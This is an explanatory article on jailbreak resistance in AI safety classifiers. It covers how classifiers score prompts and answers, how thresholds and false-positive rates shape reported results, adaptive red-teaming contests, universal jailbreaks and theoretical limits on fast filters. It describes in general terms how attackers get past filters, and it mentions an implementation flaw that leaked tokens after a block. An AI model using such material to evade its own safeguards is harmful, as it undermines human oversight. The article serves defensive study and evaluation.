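# What makes a safety classifier resist jailbreaks: parameters, training data or the design of its checks

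## What a safety classifier does and how its resistance to jailbreaks is measured

A safety classifier is a model that scores the messages users send to an AI system, or the system's answers, for harm and blocks text that scores above a set limit. Developers place these classifiers around large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, because some ways of asking for dangerous content still work on a model trained to refuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets harmful output past a system's safeguards. The classifier is separate from the guarded model, which is the one that answers users, and can block an answer the guarded model was about to give. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the classifiers on its Fable 5 model as smaller, automated AI systems that detect both requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. Some developers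 publish their classifiers for others to use, including the guard models Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

Researchers variously attribute a classifier's resistance to jailbreaks to its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), to more or better training data, or to the design of its checks. That design includes what information the checks receive, how many there are and whether they make the same mistakes. Which explanation is right matters for cost as well as safety. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, so a larger classifier raises the cost of all traffic, nearly all of which is harmless.

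### The path of one exchange

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, describes a safety classifier as a function that takes the prompt, the response or the internal signals of the guarded model and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", a stock refusal replaces the model's answer.

Working systems run this check more than once per exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Suppose a user asks it how bleach works. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly harmful. If the score is 0.02 and the operator has set the threshold at 0.5, the prompt goes through. The guarded model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each token, the output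 classifier estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score stays under the threshold to the end, the user sees the whole answer. If it crosses the threshold at the 200th token, the system stops there, but it cannot take back what the user has already read.

The software around the classifier also matters. While outside testers were attacking this system, one report at first looked like a complete jailbreak, but the team traced it to an implementation error that had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. A block also doesn't have to end in a refusal. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability.

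An attack succeeds only if it gets past both the classifier and the guarded model's own training, so Wang and colleagues distinguish two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in harmful output from the whole system, and the pass-guardrail rate is the share that the guardrail alone lets through. The attack success rate can be low even with a weak classifier if the model itself refuses many of the attempts. One test by Sharma and colleagues shows the classifiers' contribution directly, because the model refused 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts on its own and over 95% with classifiers around it.

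### Parameters, activations and the threshold

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of calculations. Its parameters are the numbers set during training, which then stay the same for every text, and the model's size is how many it has. Its activations are the intermediate results, which it computes afresh for each text. A model with more parameters costs more to run because it does more arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the common approximation that a model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, so a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations for each token it reads.

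Developers usually make a classifier by fine-tuning a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. They show it examples labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and adjust its parameters until its scores match the labels. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues has an extra final layer that turns the activations into a single score at each token.

Training produces the classifier's scores, and the operator then chooses the threshold by looking at harmless traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) over all x in C, where C is a sample of harmless exchanges, s(x) is the classifier's score for exchange x, and α is the share of harmless traffic the operator is prepared to block. With 1,000,000 harmless exchanges and α at 0.1%, the operator sorts the scores and sets the threshold just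 below the 1,000 highest. Those 1,000 exchanges are false positives, and their share of harmless traffic is the false-positive rate.

For comparing classifiers, robustness means the share of attacks that score above the threshold at a fixed false-positive rate. A hypothetical example shows why the rate has to be fixed. Two companies deploy identical copies of one classifier and test them on the same 1,000,000 harmless exchanges and the same 1,000 attacks, but choose different thresholds.

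| | False-positive rate | Harmless exchanges blocked | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.1% | 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Company B | 1% | 10,000 | 900 of 1,000 |

(The last column assumes that scores for attacks and harmless exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, with the average attack scoring 3.6 standard deviations above the average harmless exchange.) Company B can advertise an attack success rate of 10% against Company A's 30%, even though their classifiers have the same parameters, training and ability to tell harmful from harmless exchanges. Company B stops 200 more attacks but also wrongly blocks 9,000 more users. Without a false-positive rate, a low published attack success rate could reflect a better classifier or just a stricter setting.

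Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic says that a larger margin blocks more harmless prompts but gives it more confidence of catching harmful ones. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to outside attackers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to the Claude.ai website, whereas a later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The prototype's good results against those attackers therefore show how well a classifier resists jailbreaks at a setting too strict for any commercial product.

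A small change in the false-positive rate can greatly change the share of attacks detected. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in the guarded model's internal signals. For one detector and one family of attacks, the share detected rose from 11.4% to 100% as the measured false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Their results also show that a detector can miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate despite a high AUROC, a popular summary figure that gives the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that would block half of all users. Average AUROC in these tests reached 0.962, close to the perfect score of 1, but with the false-positive rate limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families.

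The limit on false positives also has to hold on real traffic. When the same team set thresholds for a 5% rate on a tidy collection of written instructions, one of the detectors wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, depending on the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, but two of their systems with the same 0.1% target still differed nearly twofold in production, refusing 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic.

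Finally, an operator can only set a useful threshold if the scores are spread out enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. At a 1% budget, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it detects.

### Static tests, adaptive red teaming and universal jailbreaks

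Studies define a successful attack differently, and some use more than one definition. In the contest for outside attackers, Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it earned at least half the marks that a model without safeguards earned on the same question. In their automated tests, an answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics, including at least two distinct harmful ones. Automated judges can also overcount harmful answers. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a standard judge had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter test of being actionable. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the false-positive rates match.

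A larger distinction is between static tests and adaptive red teaming. In a static test, researchers run the classifier on a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. For example, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers and left out every attacker whose work had gone into the training data. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they allow a clean comparison because different versions of a classifier can face the same attacks. Their weakness is that nobody designed those attacks against the version being tested. Sharma and colleagues give this caution about one of their own results, in which an improved system did better than the prototype on attacks aimed at the prototype.

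In adaptive red teaming, attackers adjust their attacks in response to the defence. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their system and estimate that 183 took an active part. They described the system's architecture to participants and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit after learning which of their answers had counted. The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

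The two methods can give quite different results for the same defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the difference for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On one guarded model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time against some defences that had looked best on the static benchmark. The gap may be smaller or larger for jailbreak classifiers, but there is little reason to expect no gap.

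Adaptive results also have a drawback, because they depend on who is attacking, for how long and for what reward. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in a paid programme found no strategy that made one of the team's systems answer every target question, but that expert attackers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, therefore lists red teaming, static evaluations and automated robustness tests as separate kinds of evidence in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, and asks developers to repeat the assessment as new jailbreaks appear.

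A successful attack may yield one harmful answer to one question, or it may be a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak as something like a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice attempting a dangerous technical process needs many correct answers and cannot check them. In their example, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of a ten-step process is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the successes are not independent, so the chance of getting all ten answers can be much higher.

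Cunningham and colleagues (2026) count high-risk vulnerabilities, which they define as attacks that get a model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Disputes over whether a model has been jailbroken can depend on the definition used. When a well-known jailbreaker claimed in June 2026 to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks.

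By the stricter measure, no defence has held completely. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. For biological misuse, though, an expert needed about 40 times longer to jailbreak one model than another released six months earlier. Davies, who works on that team, puts the times at about ten minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one, and calls time-to-break a pretty rough metric.

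### Five factors and three claims

"Bigger classifiers are safer" can mean several things, because unrelated changes tend to occur together. Classifier size is the number of parameters in the classifier itself. Compute per decision is the amount of calculation used to reach one verdict. It rises with size, but it can also change while size stays the same. A classifier that writes out its reasoning uses more compute with the same parameters. A cascade uses less on average because it sends only suspicious cases to a check that needs more compute. A linear probe has very few parameters of its own and adds little compute, but it draws on information from a much larger model by using activations that the guarded model has already computed.

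Training data affects a classifier's resistance to jailbreaks through its amount, its kind and, above all, whether it includes attacks like those the classifier will meet. Resistance also depends on whether the classifier is given the prompt, the response or both. The last factor is the number of checks and how independent they are. A second check adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when the misses coincide.

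The size claim is that, with the training data, false-positive rate and arrangement of checks held constant, a classifier with more parameters stops more attacks, and that this gain exceeds the gains from the other factors. Sharma and colleagues directly support the first part: they trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that robustness rose consistently with size. Their evidence doesn't establish the second part, because they also found gains from more data and from more varied data and did not rank the three. These results come from static tests.

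The design claim is that, for a given size and training data, changing what the classifier sees and combining checks with different blind spots improves resistance more than adding parameters does. The main evidence is the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, which red-teamers found harder to break than its predecessor, although its checks added only 3.5% as much compute as the predecessor's. This evidence comes from adaptive red teaming, which is the more realistic test, but the comparison is less controlled. Between the first system and the last, the team changed the arrangement of checks, the language models underneath the classifiers and the guarded model. Even the first step, which replaced a pair of classifiers with one that read prompt and response together, changed both context and size, because the classifier that had checked outputs was a smaller model.

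A middle position is that size improves robustness only with the right training. It comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks on models ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. The researchers counted an attack as successful only on items that the model had got right beforehand, so that ordinary errors would not be mistaken for vulnerability. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly train a model on attacks made against it, larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. Most of the tasks were simple classifications such as telling spam from ordinary email, and the attacks were automated, so the result applies to safety classifiers only by analogy.

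All three claims are about the classifier, not the intelligence of the model it guards, though the two are easy to confuse. Davies is comparing the models that answer users when he says that resistance to jailbreaks has improved more through effort and investment than through models getting smarter. He names separate classifiers as one form of that investment but doesn't say how large they should be.

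## What theory predicts about parameters, data and robustness

Mathematical results seem to support both enlarging a classifier and training it on more data. Researchers have proved that learning to resist attacks can take more examples than ordinary learning, and that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters. A third result, from cryptography, shows that a filter is limited in what it can catch if it runs much faster than the model it guards. All three results rest on assumptions about the data, the attacker or the filter, and some of those assumptions fail for text.

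### Robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many training examples a classifier needs for ordinary accuracy and for robust accuracy. Ordinary error is the chance that the classifier gets a random example wrong. Robust error is the chance that an attacker can make it get a random example wrong by changing the example within set limits. In the paper's setup, each input is a list of d numbers, and the attacker may change each number by at most ε.

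Their simplest example has two classes, each with a typical input made of d numbers that average about 1 in size. One class's typical input is the negative of the other's. Every example is its class's typical input plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise can hide the class in any single number, but all d numbers together give strong evidence of it. The team proves that a classifier built from one training example will, with high probability, make at most 1% errors, however large d is.

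An attacker can add up small changes in the same way. The classifier multiplies each input number by a learned weight and sums the results, so shifting every number by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε times the total size of the weights. After one training example, the weights are mostly noise and their total size is about dσ, while the evidence for the correct class adds up to only about d. Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the attacker then moves the sum by about εdσ/√n. This stays below d only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d when σ is at its largest.

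Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples is enough for any ε up to 1/4. They also prove that no learning algorithm of any kind can manage with fewer than about ε²√d / log d, at which point its expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer. For a fixed ε, and leaving out constants and the logarithm, the two requirements grow like this:

| Numbers per input (d) | Examples for ordinary accuracy | Examples for robust accuracy, in proportion |
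|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

This result does not depend on the number of parameters. With too few examples, a large classifier fails just as a small one does, which suggests that data matters more than size.

A second example in the same paper shows that design can sometimes replace the extra data. Every input number is either +1 or −1, with some flipped at random. One training example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and classifiers that only take weighted sums again need many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 needs just one, because an attacker who can change a number by less than 1 can't change its sign. In tests on real images, a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference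 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes.

The lower limit also assumes that the learner starts with no knowledge of the typical inputs. Schmidt and colleagues point out that prior knowledge could get around this limit. A safety classifier usually starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may need far fewer labelled attacks than the formula implies.

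### Smooth fitting needs more parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) makes the best-known theoretical argument for size. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. Moving a classifier's input by 0.05 can change its score by up to 0.5 if the constant is 10, but by at most 0.05 if the constant is 1.

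Suppose a model f with p parameters trains on n examples of d numbers each. The labels contain noise of variance σ², meaning variation that the inputs cannot predict. The model fits the training labels with an average squared error of at most σ² − η, for some η above zero, so it must have partly memorised the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

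Lip(f) ≥ (η/σ) · √(nd/p).

With 10,000 training examples of 100 numbers each, nd is 1,000,000. Leaving out η/σ and the constants, the lower bound on sensitivity falls as the model grows:

| Parameters (p) | Lower bound on sensitivity, √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 5 |
| 160,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

Quadrupling the parameters halves the bound. About 10,000 parameters are enough to fit 10,000 labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about 100 times as many.

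The proof works by counting functions. When the input dimension d is high, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A smooth function chosen in advance therefore has at most about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching n noisy labels, where L is its Lipschitz constant. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of matching the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

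The theorem gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for smoothness. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 parameters makes a sensitivity of 5 possible, but training could still produce a model with a sensitivity of 50 at either size. A developer could use the bound to rule out models that are too small, but not to show that a large model is robust. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger language models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training.

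The bound also rises with the amount of data. With p fixed, quadrupling the number of noisy examples doubles the minimum sensitivity of a model that fits them this closely. A developer who collects more data may therefore need a larger model as well. Bubeck and Sellke note that the theorem no longer applies if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite an experiment in which early stopping helped. Compressing a large trained model into a small one doesn't get around the bound, except by a logarithmic factor.

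The result depends heavily on isoperimetry, the assumption that smooth functions stay close to their average. This holds for bell-curve data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, among other cases. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) describes it as a key ingredient of the proof. Without it, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains only a lower bound of order √(n/p), which does not depend on d. In the example above, that bound is already down to 1 at 10,000 parameters, so it no longer supports using a model 100 times larger.

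Even where isoperimetry holds, the value of d is a matter of judgment, because real data vary in fewer ways than the raw count of numbers suggests. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put its effective dimension at slightly more than 10. In a calculation they call highly speculative, they suggest that robust models for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

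For text, the required number of parameters depends heavily on what d counts. Suppose a classifier has 1 billion parameters and trains on 100,000 labelled exchanges. If exchanges vary in 1,000 effective dimensions, nd is 100 million and the classifier has ten times as many parameters as it needs. If d instead counts every number in the model's representation of a 1,000-token exchange, at 4,000 numbers per token, nd is 400 billion and the classifier needs 400 times as many parameters as it has. Until somebody measures the effective dimension of such text, the formula is not a useful guide to whether a safety classifier should be larger.

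### What scaling did for image classifiers

Image classifiers come closer to meeting the conditions of these theorems, and researchers have measured how their robustness changes with scale. The standard test uses CIFAR-10 and lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range, which people barely notice. Adversarial training raised the best accuracy under attack from 44% to 71% over about six years. By then the best models were often very large and came from industrial laboratories, which raised the question of how much of the progress came from computing power.

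In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the training method and the use of synthetic images. They found that the best accuracy under attack grew with training compute raised to the power of 0.01. Ten times the compute would therefore multiply accuracy by about 1.02, raising it from 60% to a little over 61%.

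The number of parameters mattered in these experiments, but how much depended on the data. Without synthetic images, the choice of training method made a large difference. When the team added a million synthetic images, that difference shrank and model size mattered more. The fitted exponent may not be reliable, because the team tested only one small dataset, gave no confidence intervals and couldn't reproduce a published result. The published model had a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but the team's copy reached only 59.92%.

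Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated size from data more carefully. The two studies have an author in common, so they aren't fully independent. For perfect synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues model the loss, a measure of error that mixes ordinary and attacked images, as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

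where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. More parameters shrink only the first term and more images shrink only the second, while neither reduces E. Lower-quality images raise E, so poor data set a limit that no model size can overcome.

How best to divide a computing budget between model size and data also depends on image quality. By one of the team's estimates, a developer with the poorest synthetic images and ten times the budget should make the model about 5.4 times larger and the dataset about 1.9 times larger. With good images, the factors are about 3.6 and 2.7. Earlier researchers had put too much of their budget into model size. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute as the previous record-holder, but trained a model with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and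 used more images. Their model beat the record by about one percentage point.

With more computing power they reached 73.71%, a record in 2024. Their formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used, and that getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Some of the missing 10% came from flaws in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the object named in the label. Wrong answers on such images should not count as classifier errors. Jailbreak tests have the same problem when a judge counts a useless answer as harmful.

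Later work extended the question to language classifiers, as Howe and colleagues did, and to computation at the time of the decision. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, giving them more computation when answering instead of more parameters. The extra computation made one model with only light adversarial training little more robust to strong attacks, but notably more robust when the attacker could change pixels by no more than 16/255. The paper's explanation is that extra computation helps when the attacked input is close enough to the training data. If the same is true of text, a classifier given more computation would still need training on attacks similar to the ones it faces.

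### Rewordings are not small perturbations

The theorems about data and parameters, like the image experiments, concern attackers who make small numerical changes. Schmidt and colleagues call a classifier robust on an input if it gives the right answer for every variant in some permitted set. For images, that set is easy to define because it contains every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the original. For a jailbreak, the corresponding set would contain every text that gets the guarded model to provide the same harmful information. A translation belongs in that set even if it shares almost no words with the original. Nobody can list all the texts in the set, and they don't all lie close together.

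Rounding fails on text for the same reason. It works on images because an attacked pixel takes a value that a clean image would not contain. Text is already made of separate units, and a reworded request consists of ordinary words, so rounding has nothing to restore.

Smoothness isn't always desirable for text either. In an image test, a tiny change shouldn't affect the correct label, but replacing "rats" with a person's name in a question about poison changes the correct verdict from harmless to harmful. A safety classifier has to react strongly to some very small changes and ignore some very large ones. The theorems might apply if distance were measured by meaning instead of by spelling or the model's internal numbers. But the classifier would first have to represent meaning correctly, which is most of what it has to learn. Schmidt and colleagues list other kinds of change as an open problem.

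A jailbreak must get past the classifier in a form the guarded model can still interpret, whereas an image attack only has to make the classifier give the wrong label. This extra requirement could make text classifiers easier to defend than the image results suggest, particularly if the classifier interprets text about as well as the guarded model does.

### A fast filter and a slower model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the filter understands less than the guarded model. The argument involves no small perturbations, so it avoids the difficulty with rewordings. It concerns a filter that reads prompts but cannot see inside the guarded model during use. The filter must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, since otherwise it could stop every attack by blocking every prompt.

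Ball and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computation, done one step after another.

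The theorem proves that such a model exists but doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. They cite a flaw in the smart contracts of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, which people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. Their argument is a fair reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it is little help in estimating how many ordinary jailbreaks a given classifier will miss.

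The theorem limits running time, not parameters, so it isn't an argument for larger classifiers. Larger classifiers often take longer to run, but a time-lock puzzle has to be solved in sequence, so doing more arithmetic in parallel doesn't help. Making each layer of a classifier wider adds parameters but few sequential steps. A classifier that writes out its reasoning takes more steps with the same parameters, and so comes closer to what the theorem requires. Combining several fast filters doesn't help either, because the combination is itself a fast filter. The filters' errors aren't independent, since they all miss the same prompts.

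The theorem would not apply to a filter as slow as the guarded model, but running one would roughly double the computation for every request. Ball and colleagues add that a developer with a trustworthy filter as capable as the model would have little reason to use the untrusted model at all.

The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the guarded model's activations. This filter adds much less computation, because the guarded model has already done the slow part. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters with no access to a model's internals, which favours this design over enlarging a separate classifier. They don't prove that such a filter would work. The activations may contain information about a harmful request in a form that a simple check cannot read.

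A classifier can also use the guarded model's work by checking its answer, which shows how the model interpreted the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for filters that check both prompt and answer. Under the same cryptographic assumption, there are models and standards of harm for which no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model. In those cases, judging the answer is too hard, as it might be with a complicated business plan that does damage only when someone carries it out. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are closer to that case, and a classifier that checks the answer may catch them even when the prompt looked innocent.

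## Experiments that change only the size of the classifier

These theorems don't establish how much more resistant a larger text classifier is in practice. Measuring that requires running the same attacks on classifiers that differ in size but share their training data. Howe and colleagues did this mostly with classifiers for everyday tasks, and Sharma and colleagues did it with Anthropic's classifiers for chemical-weapons content. The results look contradictory at first, because size helped on only some of the everyday tasks but consistently helped the chemical-weapons classifiers.

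### Classifiers without training on attacks

Howe and colleagues started from two families of published language models. The ten Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and all learned from the same text, about 300 billion tokens, so they are unusually good for isolating the effect of size. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models are more capable but less uniform. Alibaba has not released their training data, but the team estimates that the smallest model trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

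The team turned each model into a classifier by replacing its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with a smaller one that chooses between two labels. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The team trained each one on 20,000 examples of a single task. The table gives the worst-case accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers before any attack.

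| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two conversations has the more helpful assistant | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two conversations has the more harmless assistant | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
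| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

Only Harmless resembles the work of a safety classifier, and no classifier reached 75% on it, where guessing would score about 50%.

Automated attacks added a short string of mostly meaningless text to make the classifier change its answer. The strongest attack had full access to the classifier's parameters, and the team ran it afresh on every text, so each classifier faced attacks made for it. Attack strength was the same for every size within a task but differed between tasks, so the results show how size affects robustness on a given task but not which task is easiest to attack.

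The effect of size depended on the task. On IMDB, the strongest attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, going from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack succeed more often. On WordLength, size gave no protection.

Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were similarly mixed. Larger ones resisted attacks somewhat better on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The differences between sizes were also smaller than for Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that Qwen2.5's enormous training set, much of it written by larger models, also contributed.

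Size helped most consistently in a test on Qwen2.5 chat models, rather than classifiers, that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Each larger model resisted the team's attacks better than the next smaller one. The team attributes this to the safety training that these models, unlike the classifiers, had already received. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), reported "little to no benefit" from scale without explicit defences. The later wording, that larger models are not consistently more robust, fits the IMDB result better.

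### How attack success grows with effort

A comparison at one attack strength can mislead, because two classifiers might do equally well against a short attack and very differently against a long one. Howe and colleagues therefore also measured how success grows as the attacker spends more computation. They fitted the relationship

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b,

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted for each classifier. The quantity ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so the formula means that the odds grow in proportion to κ raised to the power a. A hypothetical pair of classifiers shows how much this exponent matters. Both let through 1% of attacks at the lowest level of effort.

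| Attack computation | Success rate if a = 1 | Success rate if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 24% |

Every step of an attack runs the classifier, so a step takes about ten times as much computation on a classifier ten times larger. To remove this effect, the team divided the attack computation by the computation used in the model's original training. For Pythia, training computation also grows in proportion to model size, so the ratio measures how many steps the attack took.

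By this measure, larger Pythia classifiers generally had lower exponents on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless against the strongest attack. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, size made almost no difference. Against another attack, which needs no access to the classifier's parameters, larger Pythia spam filters had higher exponents than smaller ones. Qwen2.5 classifiers took a similar number of steps to defeat at every size.

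Attacking a larger classifier always took more computation, but this matters little when a company runs the classifier on its own machines. The company pays for that computation, while an outside attacker needs queries, accounts and time. The number of attempts is therefore a better measure of resistance, and larger classifiers did not increase it as reliably.

### Adversarial training at each size

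The results changed when Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on attacks. In each round, they attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples that mixed ordinary texts with attacked ones from the pool. The attacks grew stronger with each round. The Pythia classifiers covered the full range of sizes, but the Qwen2.5 classifiers only went up to 7 billion parameters.

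This training worked quickly at every size. On several tasks, it cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought the rate below 5% for classifiers of all sizes. Accuracy on texts without attacks usually stayed the same or improved.

Size had a clearer effect after a small amount of adversarial training, equal to 0.001% of the computation in the classifiers' original training. The team tested Pythia classifiers on Spam and Qwen2.5 classifiers on Harmless. In both families, larger classifiers were harder to attack and needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach any given level of robustness.

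Larger classifiers needed more computation to reach the same robustness. Processing one example takes about 1,500 times as much arithmetic on the largest Pythia classifier as on the smallest, so the largest would have to learn from about 1/1,500 as many examples to use the same total computation. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the team's public Pythia data and estimated that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78).

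By that estimate, a classifier ten times larger needs about four times the computation. Each example takes ten times as much computation, so the larger classifier needs only about 40% as many examples. Across the Pythia range, the largest classifier would need roughly 80 times the computation of the smallest but only about a nineteenth of the examples.

These figures may overstate the advantage of larger classifiers, because the training procedure was not the same at every size. To keep the computation roughly comparable, Howe and colleagues gave the largest Pythia classifier five rounds of training and the smallest 60, and they gradually strengthened the attacks over each classifier's full set of rounds. In the fifth round, the largest classifier trained on attacks of 64 steps and the smallest on attacks of about 13. If classifiers learn more from each example of a stronger attack, part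 of the larger classifiers' advantage came from the procedure rather than their size. Canale also notes that the training procedure varied with size.

Adversarial training improved classifiers of all sizes at comparable rates, so larger classifiers that started out more robust stayed ahead but did not widen their lead. They can still need fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, because they start closer to it. Suppose each round of training halves the attack success rate at every size. A large classifier that starts at 40% reaches 5% after three rounds, and a small one that starts at 80% takes four.

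### Attacks that the training did not include

A safety classifier has to stop jailbreaks that did not exist when its developers trained it. Howe and colleagues tested this ability by training classifiers on one kind of attack and then attacking them with another.

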